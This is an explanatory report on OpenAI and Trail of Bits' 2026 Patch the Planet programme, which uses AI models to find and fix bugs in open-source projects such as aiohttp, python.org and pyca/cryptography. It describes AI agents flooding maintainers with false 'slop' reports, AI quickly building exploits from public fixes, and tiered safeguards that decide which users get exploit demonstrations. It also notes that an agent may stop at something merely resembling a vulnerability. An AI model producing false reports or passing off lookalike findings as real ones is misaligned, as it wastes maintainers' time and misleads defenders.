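# Patch the Planet: OpenAI and Trail of Bits' programme to find and fix open-source bugs

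## How open-source bugs are reported and fixed, and what AI changed

Patch the Planet is a programme to find and fix bugs in widely used open-source software. OpenAI launched it with the security firm Trail of Bits on 22 June 2026. Security engineers run OpenAI's models over a project's code, check the results by hand, and write fixes with the project's maintainers. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already short of time before AI models began producing security reports in bulk.

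### Small projects with a long reach

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, copy, change and build into their own products. It makes up an estimated 70–90% of modern software, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* web page. A project's maintainers decide what goes into it. Anyone can propose a change, called a pull request, but it takes effect only when a maintainer merges it. Projects usually have very few maintainers. The June announcement, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year.

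Log4j is the standard example of what this can lead to. It records what a Java program is doing, and volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. By 2021 developers had built it into thousands of other software packages. That December a flaw became public that let attackers run their own commands on someone else's machine over a network (remote code execution). Nobody had a list of Log4j's users, so companies first had to search their own systems for it. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel. The panel found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, but it expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

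### One vulnerability, from report to update

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow. Most projects handle vulnerabilities through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately and the flaw becomes public only once a fix is ready. The finder may be a user, a hired auditor or an independent researcher.

Someone who finds a flaw first has to reach the right person. Many projects publish instructions in a file called SECURITY.md, and GitHub, which hosts much open-source code, offers a private inbox for such reports. A finder who can't see where to send a report may post the flaw in public or give up. GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report* points out that, by default, maintainers are not notified when a report arrives in the inbox. A good report lists the steps that reproduce the problem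 and includes a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the suspected vulnerability is real. The engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba who reported the Log4j flaw on 24 November 2021 sent Apache a single email with a description, a pointer to the faulty code and a proof of concept.

The next step is triage, which means sorting reports by whether they are real, new and serious. Maintainers of small projects do this themselves, while a larger project may have a security team of three to seven people. Under the *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, a problem is a vulnerability if it compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. Many reports fail this test because they describe an ordinary bug, intended behaviour or a way to make the software slightly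 sturdier.

Whether a reported bug counts as a vulnerability depends largely on the project's threat model, its written statement of which attackers and misuse it defends against. *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts the server-management system Kubernetes, gives a simple example. If a program requires full control of the machine to run, using it to do something that needs full control is not a vulnerability. A report that claims otherwise is a false positive, but ruling it out can still take hours or days.

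If a vulnerability is real, someone then has to judge how severe it is, usually using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs up to 10. Log4j scored 10.0 because the attack was easy, needed no account or special rights, and required no action by the victim. A vulnerability also gets a CVE, a public identification number that lets everyone refer to the same problem. Minor and severe vulnerabilities alike can have CVEs, so the number of CVEs doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities are.

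Maintainers request a CVE number from one of many organisations authorised to assign it, some of which also supply a score. The US standards agency, NIST, used to add its own score to every CVE as a second opinion. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the agency could not keep up, even though it analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would analyse only CVEs that met its priority criteria. It also said it would no longer routinely rescore flaws that already had a score, so the first score is now often the only one.

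Meanwhile, those who know of the flaw keep it secret for an agreed period, called the embargo. Its length varies. A mailing list for makers of Linux distributions allows at most 14 days, the coordination centre CERT/CC publishes after 45, and Google's deadline is 90. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, sets no fixed deadline. It requires a security engineer to review each report before it goes out, and normally delays publication until the maintainer agrees. A longer embargo gives attackers more time to find the flaw while users know nothing about it, but one that is too short leaves users with a public flaw and no fix. Some projects also warn large distributors and cloud providers in advance so that they can prepare, but each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak.

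Maintainers write the fix in private where they can, because an attacker who sees the change can work out what it repairs. But fewer people then review the patch, and OpenSSF notes that GitHub's private workspaces lack access to a project's automated tests, so maintainers have to run the tests on their own machines.

Apache fixed the Log4j flaw in public instead, because it judged an embargo impractical for such widely used software. It discussed the fix in public pull requests from 29 November and released a test version on 6 December. Three days later, a Chinese security company posted a partly redacted screenshot of a working attack on the messaging service WeChat, and reports of real attacks appeared on Twitter. Apache brought its official release forward to 10 December. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to suppose that the security company, or someone connected with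 it, had found the flaw by reading the test version, but could not confirm this.

The maintainers' control ends when they release the fix. They publish the fixed version with an advisory listing the affected versions, and automated tools alert developers whose products include an affected version. Those developers then have to update their products, and their customers have to install the updates. Meanwhile, the fix is public, so anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the vulnerability.

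That comparison used to be slow, specialist work. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, points out that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the fix for the flaw it used, and that in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 such vulnerabilities took attackers a month or more to exploit. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* reports that building the attack takes hours with current models. Attackers still have to find targets and get past their defences. Even so, a hospital device or factory controller that accepts updates only during fixed maintenance windows has lost most of the time it had to be updated before an attack was ready. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that embargoes are also less useful, because AI agents can build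 a working attack from public clues about a flaw even when the official details are secret.

### Too many reports, first false and then true

Open-source bug reporting used to rely on reports being hard to write. Finding a vulnerability took skill and patience, so a detailed, confident report was probably worth a maintainer's afternoon. Language models made such reports easy to write, so maintainers can no longer use detail and confidence to judge which ones are worth investigating.

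The early trouble was "AI slop", fluent reports of problems that did not exist. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in April, Willy Tarreau, who works on security for the kernel at the core of the Linux operating system, said that the kernel's private security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. Over the following year that rose to perhaps ten, and he attributed the increase to slop. Even a proof of concept stopped being reliable evidence. CNCF lists demonstrations that do not compile, and others in which the model has copied part of a project's code into a new program and attacked the copy. Attacks on a copy can look convincing, but often the real software is safe.

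Then the models got better. Tarreau wrote that from the start of 2026 the kernel list was receiving five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, so the team had to bring in more maintainers. The list also began to get duplicates every day, with different people reporting the same bug. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* relates that in May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" and blamed duplicates from people running the same tools. If two honest researchers can find the same flaw within days, an attacker with a similar model can too, and an embargo then protects much less than it used to.

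The number of CVEs published for the Linux kernel also rose. Releases 6.9 to 6.19 averaged about 500 each. The figure was around 1,000 from release 7.0 and passed 1,500 in 7.2, according to TechSpot (2026). Most of these flaws are low priority or in obsolete drivers, so the threefold rise overstates the increase in danger. It reflects the workload better, since somebody has to deal with the minor flaws too.

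In some places, bad reports kept arriving alongside good ones. In March, *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (Axios, 2026) described agents pestering maintainers, but also reported that an agent from the security company Aisle had found three real flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In May, GitHub began requiring a working proof of concept for reports about its own products. In October, a Linux Foundation survey found that slop hit the largest projects hardest and that their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). A mix of good and bad reports is arguably worse for maintainers than bad reports alone, because they cannot safely ignore it.

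People disagree about where the work piles up. OpenAI said in its June announcement that the bottleneck used to be finding vulnerabilities and is now patching them. Two months earlier, CNCF wrote that many projects were stuck at triage, and that Kubernetes, which is better organised than most, was only starting to get stuck at fixing. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026), lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, also described assessment as the slow step, taking hours to days per report, and said the fix is usually quick once the flaw is confirmed.

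The maintainers' version seems more believable for a typical bug, though the PHP case later in 2026 shows how long a difficult fix can take. On either account, a helper who sends only raw findings makes things worse. A pilot that GitHub and Microsoft ran on six projects gives a sense of how much sifting is needed. According to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, it began with thousands of AI findings and ended with 99 checked, private reports, or at most about one report for every twenty findings.

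### Daybreak, its models and Codex

OpenAI announced Daybreak, the cybersecurity programme that includes Patch the Planet, on 11 May 2026. According to Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026), its premise at launch was that developers should build defence into software from the start. Anthropic already had a comparable scheme for selected researchers, Project Glasswing. Daybreak combines OpenAI's models, partnerships with security companies, and Codex Security, a tool that looks for vulnerabilities in a codebase, tests whether they are real and drafts patches. By November OpenAI was also offering $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups including local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers.

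A model that can write a proof of concept for a defender can also write one for an attacker, so OpenAI limits who can use which capabilities. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. In its example, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to demonstrate a published flaw. The same model wrote the demonstration for a user whom OpenAI had vetted for defensive work, but would not try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group doing authorised attack testing, did try it on a live system. Safeguards still block malicious activity such as stealing passwords or breaking into third parties' systems. In August OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue for general-purpose models and Daybreak Red for specialised ones, and said that individual users would need hardware security keys from 1 September, according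 to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

GPT-5.5-Cyber was the specialised model when Patch the Planet launched. The May preview was mainly GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals; the full version of 22 June was also more capable. On CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, it scored 85.6% against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The gap was wider on ExploitGym, where the agent must turn a known vulnerability into a working attack, with scores of 39.5% and 25.95%. SEC-bench Pro is closest to the work in Patch the Planet, since it asks for discovery and a proof of concept in complex software, and the scores there were 69.8% and 63.1%. A maintainer can't tell from these scores how many false positives to expect. The model also still refused requests fairly often. In an internal OpenAI test of advanced security requests, it completed 57.3%, while its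 August successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%.

The engineers used these models through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, Codex works in a loop. It calls the model, carries out the actions requested in the model's output, such as reading a file or running a command, and repeats until the task is complete or the user cancels. Its /goal feature gives the agent an objective to pursue until a success condition is met, and the text of the goal is both the instruction and the test for being done. Codex can then work unattended for many hours, and stops when it is confident that it has met the condition, according to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*. The wording of the goal is therefore critical in bug hunting, because an agent told only to find a vulnerability may stop at something that merely resembles one. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet*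 (2026) also says that good results depend on the prompt, the scope of the search and the number of outcomes each run must deliver.

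## The launch in June 2026 and how the programme works

OpenAI announced Patch the Planet on 22 June 2026. On the same day, it released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, updated Codex Security and opened a scheme that lets security companies use its models in the services they sell. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains who takes part and how the programme works. Trail of Bits' companion post, *Introducing Patch the Planet*, gives more detail on the results of a five-day sprint that the engineers had already completed on the first projects.

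### Who does what

OpenAI provides the models and at least some of the money. In its wider Daybreak announcement, OpenAI said it was funding the security researchers, while Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that it was "helping fund" the programme. Neither gave an amount, so it is unclear how much of the engineers' time OpenAI pays for and how much Trail of Bits contributes. Access to the models is also valuable, because a volunteer who maintains a small library might well not qualify for GPT-5.5-Cyber but can still benefit from it through an engineer who does.

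Trail of Bits provides the engineers. The firm says it has worked with open-source projects for more than a decade. It cleared the schedules of dozens of people to commit its whole security research organisation to the opening sprint. Since then, it has offered each project one engineer for one week.

OpenAI also brought in HackerOne, which runs a platform for reporting vulnerabilities, and Calif, a security research firm. It said the two would handle triage, coordinated disclosure and further bug hunting, but did not say which company would do what. A second OpenAI post with the same main title, *Patch the Planet* of 21 October, credits Calif with finding a critical flaw in the programming language PHP as part of the programme.

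Maintainers decide which patches go into their projects and how to disclose the flaws, and they used this control from the start. The maintainers of the programming language Go asked Trail of Bits to file issues (entries in a project's bug tracker) instead of sending patches. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote the fixes themselves. After the PHP case, OpenAI proposed a plan for critical flaws that would also give maintainers the final say on who gets early warning, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026).

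### One engagement, step by step

Maintainers apply through a short form on the programme's web page. Trail of Bits invites applications from anyone who maintains "something the world depends on" and selects from the applicants, which leaves it a lot of discretion. In the first week, its engineers paired up with every maintainer they could contact, without waiting for applications. By the end of that week, the programme had a growing waiting list.

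The engagement begins with a scoping conversation. The engineers ask what help the project needs, such as checking existing reports, writing patches, improving its automated build and test system, or doing longer-term security work. They also learn what others have already examined. One maintainer commented on the programme page that they particularly valued telling the engineers about past security reviews and pointing them to code that had received less attention. The conversation probably also saves work later, because an engineer who knows what a project defends against can discard many false positives without asking the maintainers.

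An engineer then spends a full week on the codebase, using Codex to run the search. The engineer sets the objective, looks at what comes back and refines the prompt. In the first week the teams relied on a few established techniques that used to take a lot of manual preparation:

- Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs to make it misbehave. The slow part is building the setup around the program, and GPT-5.5-Cyber built one in less than a day.
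- Variant analysis means using a known bug to search for others with the same cause. The engineers built a pipeline that takes in old CVEs, extracts the pattern behind each and has Codex look for the same pattern in the project's code.
- Differential testing means giving the same input to several programs that should agree and investigating where they differ. It suits cryptography, where many libraries implement the same standards. Somebody has to write code that connects each library to a common test, and Codex wrote it. The team had results within days, where it would have expected to need weeks or months.

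The engineers also used Codex to write tests based on a project's specifications and internet standards, to check whether the software works as documented.

A candidate in the variant-analysis pipeline must pass two checks for false positives and further checks for duplicates, all by AI agents, before an engineer looks at it. But the programme's main promise to maintainers is that a person checks every finding. An engineer reproduces the evidence, compares it with the project's documentation and threat model, removes duplicates and reassesses the severity. This is necessary because, according to OpenAI's launch post, the models are good at finding vulnerabilities but also produce many false positives. Neither company's launch post gives the number of candidates that the engineers rejected, which would be the best guide to how much the human check adds.

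Trail of Bits said duplicates are the easiest part of the check, because even a simple AI tool can compare a new report with the open ones, especially if it looks at which lines of code each report concerns. Severity is harder, since models rate everything as critical without guidance. The firm's general tool for filtering out false positives, fp-check, helped only to a point, and documentation written for the particular project helped more. Results were most consistent when a project's AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for AI agents, specified which security documents the model should consult. This advice is also useful to maintainers outside the programme, since anyone who uses a model to examine their code can use the same file.

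If a finding passes the check and the maintainers want a patch and tests, the engineer writes them and submits them in the form the project prefers. The maintainers review the patch like any other pull request. Disclosure follows the project's usual process. An ordinary bug can go straight into the public tracker, while a vulnerability normally goes through a private channel.

Selected maintainers also receive six months of ChatGPT Pro, a paid subscription to OpenAI's chatbot, and conditional access to Codex Security, although the launch posts do not state the conditions. OpenAI also promised API credits, which pay for using its models from other software, and said projects could spend them on core development, automating maintainers' chores and preparing releases. Trail of Bits adds ready-made AI workflows for removing duplicates, triage and patching. Because the subscription expires, the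 tests and documentation that the engineers leave behind may be worth more in the long run.

### The first week in numbers

The first week covered 19 projects. Trail of Bits reported hundreds of bugs, 64 public pull requests and 51 public issues. Maintainers had merged 37 of the pull requests and closed 19 of the issues with a fix by 11 a.m. US Eastern time on 22 June, when the firm last updated its count.

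"Hundreds" is the vaguest of these figures, and the sources differ on what it counts. Trail of Bits called them "discovered bugs", while OpenAI called them "security issues" in one announcement and "issues for review" in the other. Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* turned this into "hundreds of legitimate bugs". The pull requests and issues are much easier to check because Trail of Bits (2026) published an itemised list of them. The table shows where the pull requests went.

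| Project | What it is | Merged | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| RustCrypto | Cryptography libraries for the language Rust | 10 | 4 |
| aiohttp | Python networking library | 8 | 0 |
| python.org and release tools | Python's website and the scripts that publish new versions | 7 | 2 |
| go-jose and Let's Encrypt | Go library for signed and encrypted data; free issuer of website certificates | 5 | 4 |
| NATS Server | System for passing messages between programs | 2 | 2 |
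| pyca/cryptography | Python cryptography library | 2 | 4 |
| freenginx | Web server | 0 | 3 |
| Go | Programming language | 0 | 0 |
| All others | | 3 | 8 |
| Total | | 37 | 27 |

The other participants the two companies named at launch were curl, Python itself, Sigstore (which lets developers sign their releases), urllib3 (a Python library for web requests), PyPI (the index Python users download packages from), the messaging app SimpleX and the database Valkey.

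Three rows of the table account for 25 of the 37 merged pull requests, so the total is a poor guide to how a typical project fared. Trail of Bits' engineers wrote at most 28 of them. The company announced that its engineers had shown up with patches and that 37 had been merged, but its own list attributes the eight aiohttp fixes and one of the go-jose fixes to the projects' maintainers. The maintainers wrote those nine fixes in response to the engineers' reports, so the programme still deserves credit for them, but writing them took some of the maintainer time that the programme was meant to save.

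The issue count makes the maintainers' response look slower than it was. Go accounts for 18 of the 51 issues, all still open on 22 June, and its maintainers had asked for issues without patches. In the other projects, maintainers had closed 19 of 33 issues within about a week. Adding issues and pull requests together would overcount the bugs, because many are counted in both columns. In NATS Server, for instance, an engineer filed an issue about user permissions not updating properly, and a separate pull request fixed it.

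### What the public counts leave out, and what they include

The public list leaves out much of the security work. Several projects take reports through HackerOne, GitHub's private advisories or mailing lists, and develop fixes in private copies of their code. Most of that work was still secret when Trail of Bits published its figures. The missing items are probably more serious on average than the visible ones, since finders should report dangerous flaws privately. Many of the public Go issues concern small departures from a standard, such as a function that will create a certificate with the serial number zero. Outsiders therefore could not tell from the June list how many severe vulnerabilities the programme had found.

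But the list also includes plenty of work that has little to do with vulnerabilities. A maintainer may merge a pull request just because it adds a feature or makes a message clearer. One of the merged RustCrypto changes added support for serde, a common Rust library for saving and loading data. Engineers also corrected how SimpleX tracks storage and clarified a confirmation message for PyPI's administrators. Several other RustCrypto changes fixed arithmetic that could give wrong results in unusual cases. Such errors matter in a library that other cryptography depends on, but an attacker can't necessarily exploit them.

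Trail of Bits wrote that its best contributions were arguably "not even bug or security fixes", and gave more space to new tests and automatic security scanning than to individual bugs. According to Risky Bulletin's *Trail of Bits and OpenAI patch the planet* (2026), the firm's founder and chief executive, Dan Guido, said in an interview the firm sponsored that the engineers were spending as much time on development processes and architecture as on finding and fixing bugs. This seems a sensible use of the engineers' time, because an automatic check can catch the same kind of mistake after they have moved on. But it means that a count of merged pull requests measures how much help a project accepted, and only loosely how much safer its users are.

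### Growth after the launch

More than 30 projects had committed to take part by launch day, including the 19 from the first week. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), a field report on the widely used compression library zlib, still gave the figure as "more than 30" on 2 July. By early November the programme page listed 72 codebases under review. One project can have several codebases, as Python does with its website and release tools, so this is not a count of projects.

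The best-known additions were larger and older projects, including the Rust compiler, PHP and the Linux kernel. The programme's work changed as they joined. Two engineers and a handful of volunteers can handle a bug in a small library on their own, but PHP runs a large share of the world's websites, and OpenAI spent two months leading a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security companies to deal with its flaws. The models had also changed by then, and Calif made its PHP discovery with GPT-5.6 Sol.

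### Has finding bugs become the easy part?

After the first week, Trail of Bits concluded that "finding the bugs is now the easy part". With Codex running the searches, it wrote, work that used to take weeks or months takes hours. It said most of the effort now goes into confirming that a finding is real, getting its severity right, writing a patch that the maintainer will accept, strengthening the surrounding code and coordinating disclosure.

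This claim is broader than OpenAI's, which covered only patching. It includes assessment, the step that CNCF and curl's Daniel Stenberg had found slow, so it fits their experience better. It also explains the programme's design better, because if patching were the only problem, OpenAI could give maintainers a tool that writes patches and would have less reason to pay for engineers.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the claim. OpenAI released an improved patching tool on the same day it made the claim, and Trail of Bits sells the kind of expert labour it says has become scarce. But others reached similar conclusions. Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, an open letter from June 2026 for a Linux Foundation project, warned that AI-driven discovery was outstripping maintainers' capacity to patch. OpenAI joined, so the letter is not fully independent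 support, but its competitors Anthropic and Google joined too. The GitHub and Microsoft pilot that Wolf and Cochran described is better evidence, since it shows how much sifting raw findings need before they become reports worth sending. The programme's own later record is also consistent with the claim, since fixes had been merged for less than a quarter of the reported issues by early November.

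The weaker half of the claim is that finding bugs is easy. Finding them was easy for specialists who had a restricted model and knew which technique to try on which code. One project whose maintainer is quoted on the programme page had been audited the year before, and "countless people" had since run AI tools on its code. Patch the Planet still found nine new vulnerabilities there in four days. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so this may be an unusually good case. But if finding bugs were easy for everyone with a model, somebody would presumably have reported those nine already.

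## Three Python projects in the first week

The 19 projects of the first week included aiohttp, python.org and pyca/cryptography, and the engineers did a different kind of work for each. They reported vulnerabilities privately to aiohttp's maintainers, who fixed them themselves. For python.org, the engineers put much of their effort into checks that keep running after they have left. For pyca/cryptography, they compared the library's behaviour with that of other libraries.

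### aiohttp: private reports and quick fixes

Python developers use aiohttp to send web requests and run web servers. aio-libs, the largely volunteer group that maintains it, says Trail of Bits privately reported ten issues, which led to eight CVEs. ALT Linux's *ALT-PU-2026-9101-4* (2026) reproduces the advisories for all eight. The table shows what each flaw allowed and its severity score out of 10.

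| Problem | What it allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Queued requests | A client could queue unlimited requests and use up the server's memory | 6.6 |
| Incomplete websocket messages | Large unfinished messages could get past the limits on memory use | 6.6 |
| Overlong lines | Oversized lines in a request could get past the length limit and use up memory | 6.6 |
| Compressed requests | The server could unpack a compressed request into memory all at once | 6.6 |
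| Login credentials | After a redirect, aiohttp could answer a login challenge from the wrong site | 6.3 |
| Server name check | aiohttp could skip a check of the server's name when it reused a connection | 2.7 |
| Files left open | A client that disconnected early could leave files open for a while | 1.7 |
| Saved cookies | aiohttp could send cookies to subdomains that should not receive them | 1.3 |

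An attacker could use the four highest-scoring flaws to slow or crash a server, but not to steal data. In three of the four, aiohttp already had a limit, but it didn't cover every case. For example, a line may arrive over the network in several pieces, and aiohttp's faster parser compared each piece with the limit on line length without adding them up. The parser now checks the total, according to the release notes, *github aio-libs/aiohttp v3.14.1*. The fourth flaw was that the request queue had no limit, so the maintainers added one.

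The cookie flaw involves "host-only" cookies. A cookie is data that a website gives a client to send back on later visits, often to show that the user has logged in. A host-only cookie from example.com should go back to example.com but not to shop.example.com. aiohttp followed this rule until a program saved its cookies to disk and loaded them again. The saved file left out the host-only mark, so a subdomain could then receive session data meant for the main site. The flaw affects only programs that save their cookies, and it matters most when someone less trusted runs the subdomain, so a low score seems reasonable.

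The credentials problem involved digest authentication, which lets a client prove that it knows a password without sending it. The server sends a challenge, and the client replies with a digest, a value calculated from the challenge and the password. If a site redirected aiohttp to another site, aiohttp could answer the new site's challenge using the password for the original one. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54276* (2026), an attacker would probably need a second weakness on the original site to cause the redirect. The attacker would also receive only the digest, which is little use unless the cryptography is weak or the user has reused a password. The fix ties the credentials to the site that received the first request.

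Trail of Bits reported that the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours, seven of them in a single five-hour window. aio-libs says this happened "a couple of days later". The two accounts are compatible if Trail of Bits counted from when the maintainers started work, and either would be fast. One maintainer, who uses the name bdraco, wrote seven of the eight fixes, so the speed depended heavily on one person having time that week. bdraco also wrote two similar fixes in that release that Trail of Bits did not count, which may account for the other two of the ten issues.

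The change log of aiohttp (2026) dates the fixed version, 3.14.1, to 7 June. GitHub published the cookie advisory in its database on 15 June, and the CVE records followed on 22 June, the day the programme launched. The ALT Linux distribution released its updated package on 2 July, 25 days after the fix came out. Even when maintainers fix a bug quickly, users who get aiohttp through a distribution still have to wait for the distribution to update its package.

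Eight CVEs may also sound worse than they are, because aio-libs issues a CVE for anything that could plausibly affect users and so may issue more than similar projects do. Still, eight is a good result for one short engagement, given what other audits found. An audit by the firm Radically Open Security had already led to five CVEs, with fixes released in January 2026. A separate AI-assisted audit, using a tool from GitHub's security researchers, found only one more minor vulnerability in aiohttp.

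### python.org: checks that outlast a single bug

python.org is where many people download Python, so control over its download links would be valuable to an attacker. The work there began with a flaw that Trail of Bits had not found. On 23 February 2026, Splitline Ng of the security firm DEVCORE reported that the interface for managing releases accepted an administrator's username with any key at all. According to Larson (2026), in *Mitigated API authentication bypass for python.org download metadata*, the flaw had been in the code since 2014. An attacker could not have altered the existing files, but could have changed the links that visitors saw, including the links to the material for verifying a download.

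The Python team fixed the flaw within 48 hours and found no sign that anyone had used it. The site had kept its request logs for only three days, so the better evidence came from database backups and checks of the digital signatures on released files. Staff then audited the code by hand. In April they ran AI auditing tools on it and found no further problems with authentication (establishing who someone is) or authorisation (deciding what that person may do). OpenAI paid for a third-party audit, which Trail of Bits began on 1 June.

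A day later, one of its engineers (username e-q) opened a pull request to change an old version of the same interface, which the site still supports. *Tighten legacy v1 API boundaries* (2026) treats any request without a key as anonymous and lets only active staff with a key make changes. Seth Larson, the Python Software Foundation's security developer, commented on six places in the code and approved the change after e-q revised it and added tests.

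Trail of Bits describes the result as closing an authorisation gap, but does not say whether an outsider could have exploited it. Even so, AI tools had examined this code less than six weeks earlier and reported nothing about authorisation. The engineers may have asked better questions or had a better model, but it is hard to tell which because Larson does not name the April tools.

Several other changes limit the damage if something goes wrong again:

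- Bulk deletion now affects only the files of the requested release. Before the change, a mistake by an honest release manager could have been as harmful as an attack.
- Each download comes with small companion files, such as signatures, that help users verify it. The site could list a companion file that belonged to a different download. It now checks that the two match, and rejects new links that don't use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection.
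- Larson's team had already made the database reject links to anywhere except python.org. An intruder who got past the login would still be unable to send users to another site.

The engineers also worked on how the project builds and tests its code. Python.org uses GitHub Actions, a service that automatically runs tasks, defined in files called workflows, when someone proposes or merges a change. A badly written workflow can run a stranger's code with permission to publish software in the project's name. *github actions security in python packages* (2026) describes how an attacker used such a flaw to put a cryptocurrency-mining program into two releases of a Python package, then uploaded two more malicious versions with a stolen access token. The package's maintainers had fixed the underlying bug in August 2024, but it came back ten days after they published an advisory about it.

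A tool called zizmor flags such weaknesses in workflow files, including excessive permissions and leaked credentials. Trail of Bits' engineers ran it on python.org's workflows, fixed everything it flagged, and added it to the project's automatic checks. The last step matters because, as snarky.ca's *How to publish to PyPI using GitHub Actions securely* points out, a single run deals with existing problems but can't prevent new ones.

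The scripts that publish new Python versions needed more ordinary repairs. One script could register only some of a release's files and still finish without an obvious failure. It now stops with an error. Two other changes were awaiting review on 22 June. One makes commands sent to other machines safer, and the other uploads a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a program, for Python's Windows versions. Such lists would have made it much easier for companies to find Log4j in their software in 2021.

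This work doesn't produce an impressive vulnerability count, but Trail of Bits said it was proudest of the lasting improvements here. That seems right, because python.org's original flaw survived for 12 years and no single audit can protect a site for that long.

### pyca/cryptography: testing libraries against each other

pyca/cryptography is a Python library for encrypting data, checking signatures and reading certificates. It is the eleventh most-downloaded package on PyPI, according to Trail of Bits. Errors in such a library can be hard to notice. A crash is obvious, but a library that wrongly accepts a bad certificate appears to be working. To catch the error, a test needs the right answer for each input, and working that out by hand is slow.

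Differential testing avoids most of this work by comparing one library's answer with another's. For example, a tester might give the same four website certificates to two libraries, A and B. A certificate is a signed file that links a website's name to a cryptographic key, in a format set by the X.509 standard.

| Certificate | Library A | Library B | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in every respect | Accepts | Accepts | Nothing |
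| Has an invalid signature | Rejects | Rejects | Nothing |
| Contains the email address "alice@", with no domain | Accepts | Rejects | Investigates |
| Contains an error that neither library checks for | Accepts | Accepts | Nothing, and misses the error |

For the third certificate, the tester looks up the standard, finds that an email address must have a domain, and concludes that A is wrong. If a program uses the address to decide who may log in, the mistake could be a vulnerability. If no program relies on the address, it is a small departure from the standard. In other cases both libraries may be right, because standards sometimes leave room for choice, or one may be lenient on purpose to read old certificates. So a disagreement shows only where to look. The last certificate shows the method's main weakness, that it can't find a mistake all the libraries share.

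Trail of Bits reported a real case like the email example in one of the issues it filed with the Go project, saying that Go's certificate reader accepts email addresses with empty domains. The firm did not say which technique it used to find this.

Setting up this comparison used to be tedious. The libraries may be written in different languages, such as Python, Go or Rust, and each has its own commands, error messages and way of representing a certificate. For every library, an engineer has to write a small program that passes it the common input in the right form and translates the result into something comparable, such as "accept" or "reject". Mistakes in these programs also produce false disagreements, which someone then has to investigate. OpenAI said that Codex improved the programs it wrote over repeated attempts, so the engineers could run large numbers of generated inputs through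 several libraries at once.

One finding was a problem in how pyca/cryptography handled AES-GCM, a common encryption method. AES-GCM attaches a tag to each message that lets the recipient check whether it was altered. With an ideal tag of *t* bits, a random forgery succeeds with probability 1/2<sup>*t*</sup>. A full tag has 128 bits, which makes guessing impractical. With only 32 bits, the chance is about one in 4.3 billion, which may be within reach of an attacker who can make enough attempts. AES-GCM also has other weaknesses, and IETF's *GCM-SST* (2025) notes that developers typically don't use it with short tags.

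The project has dealt with short tags before. In Cryptography-dev's *GCM tag truncation, backwards compatibility*, a developer called it "terrible" that most applications would silently accept tags cut to 32 bits. A later security fix made one decryption function enforce a minimum length. The 2026 change makes the library raise an error early when a program asks for a short tag but supplies the tag only later. The maintainers had merged it by 22 June. Given the earlier fixes, the problem was probably modest, and Trail of Bits did not give it a severity rating.

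The comparison also revealed several differences in how libraries handle X.509 certificates. Trail of Bits did not describe them individually but plans to add them to x509-limbo, a collection of test certificates that developers of other libraries can also use.

Trail of Bits called the technique "high-signal", meaning that a large share of its results were worth an expert's time. It did not publish the number of disagreements or how many were real bugs. The results made public in June are better evidence that differential testing now takes little effort than that it finds severe vulnerabilities.

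### What maintainers can do about AI reports

Trail of Bits said that pyca's written security documentation was "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives among its bug candidates, but gave no figures. Such documentation can help because a model can work out from the code what a function does, but often not what the project promises its users. For example, a library may include an old, weak encryption method because some users still need to read old files. A model may report this as a critical flaw. If the documentation says that the method is weak and explains why it is there, the model has a reason to drop the report.

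AI reports often fail in this way. In Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, one maintainer says the other AI-generated reports their project receives are usually right that a bug exists but "almost always wrong about the security model". A general filter such as fp-check can't fully solve this, because it has no access to a project's unwritten promises.

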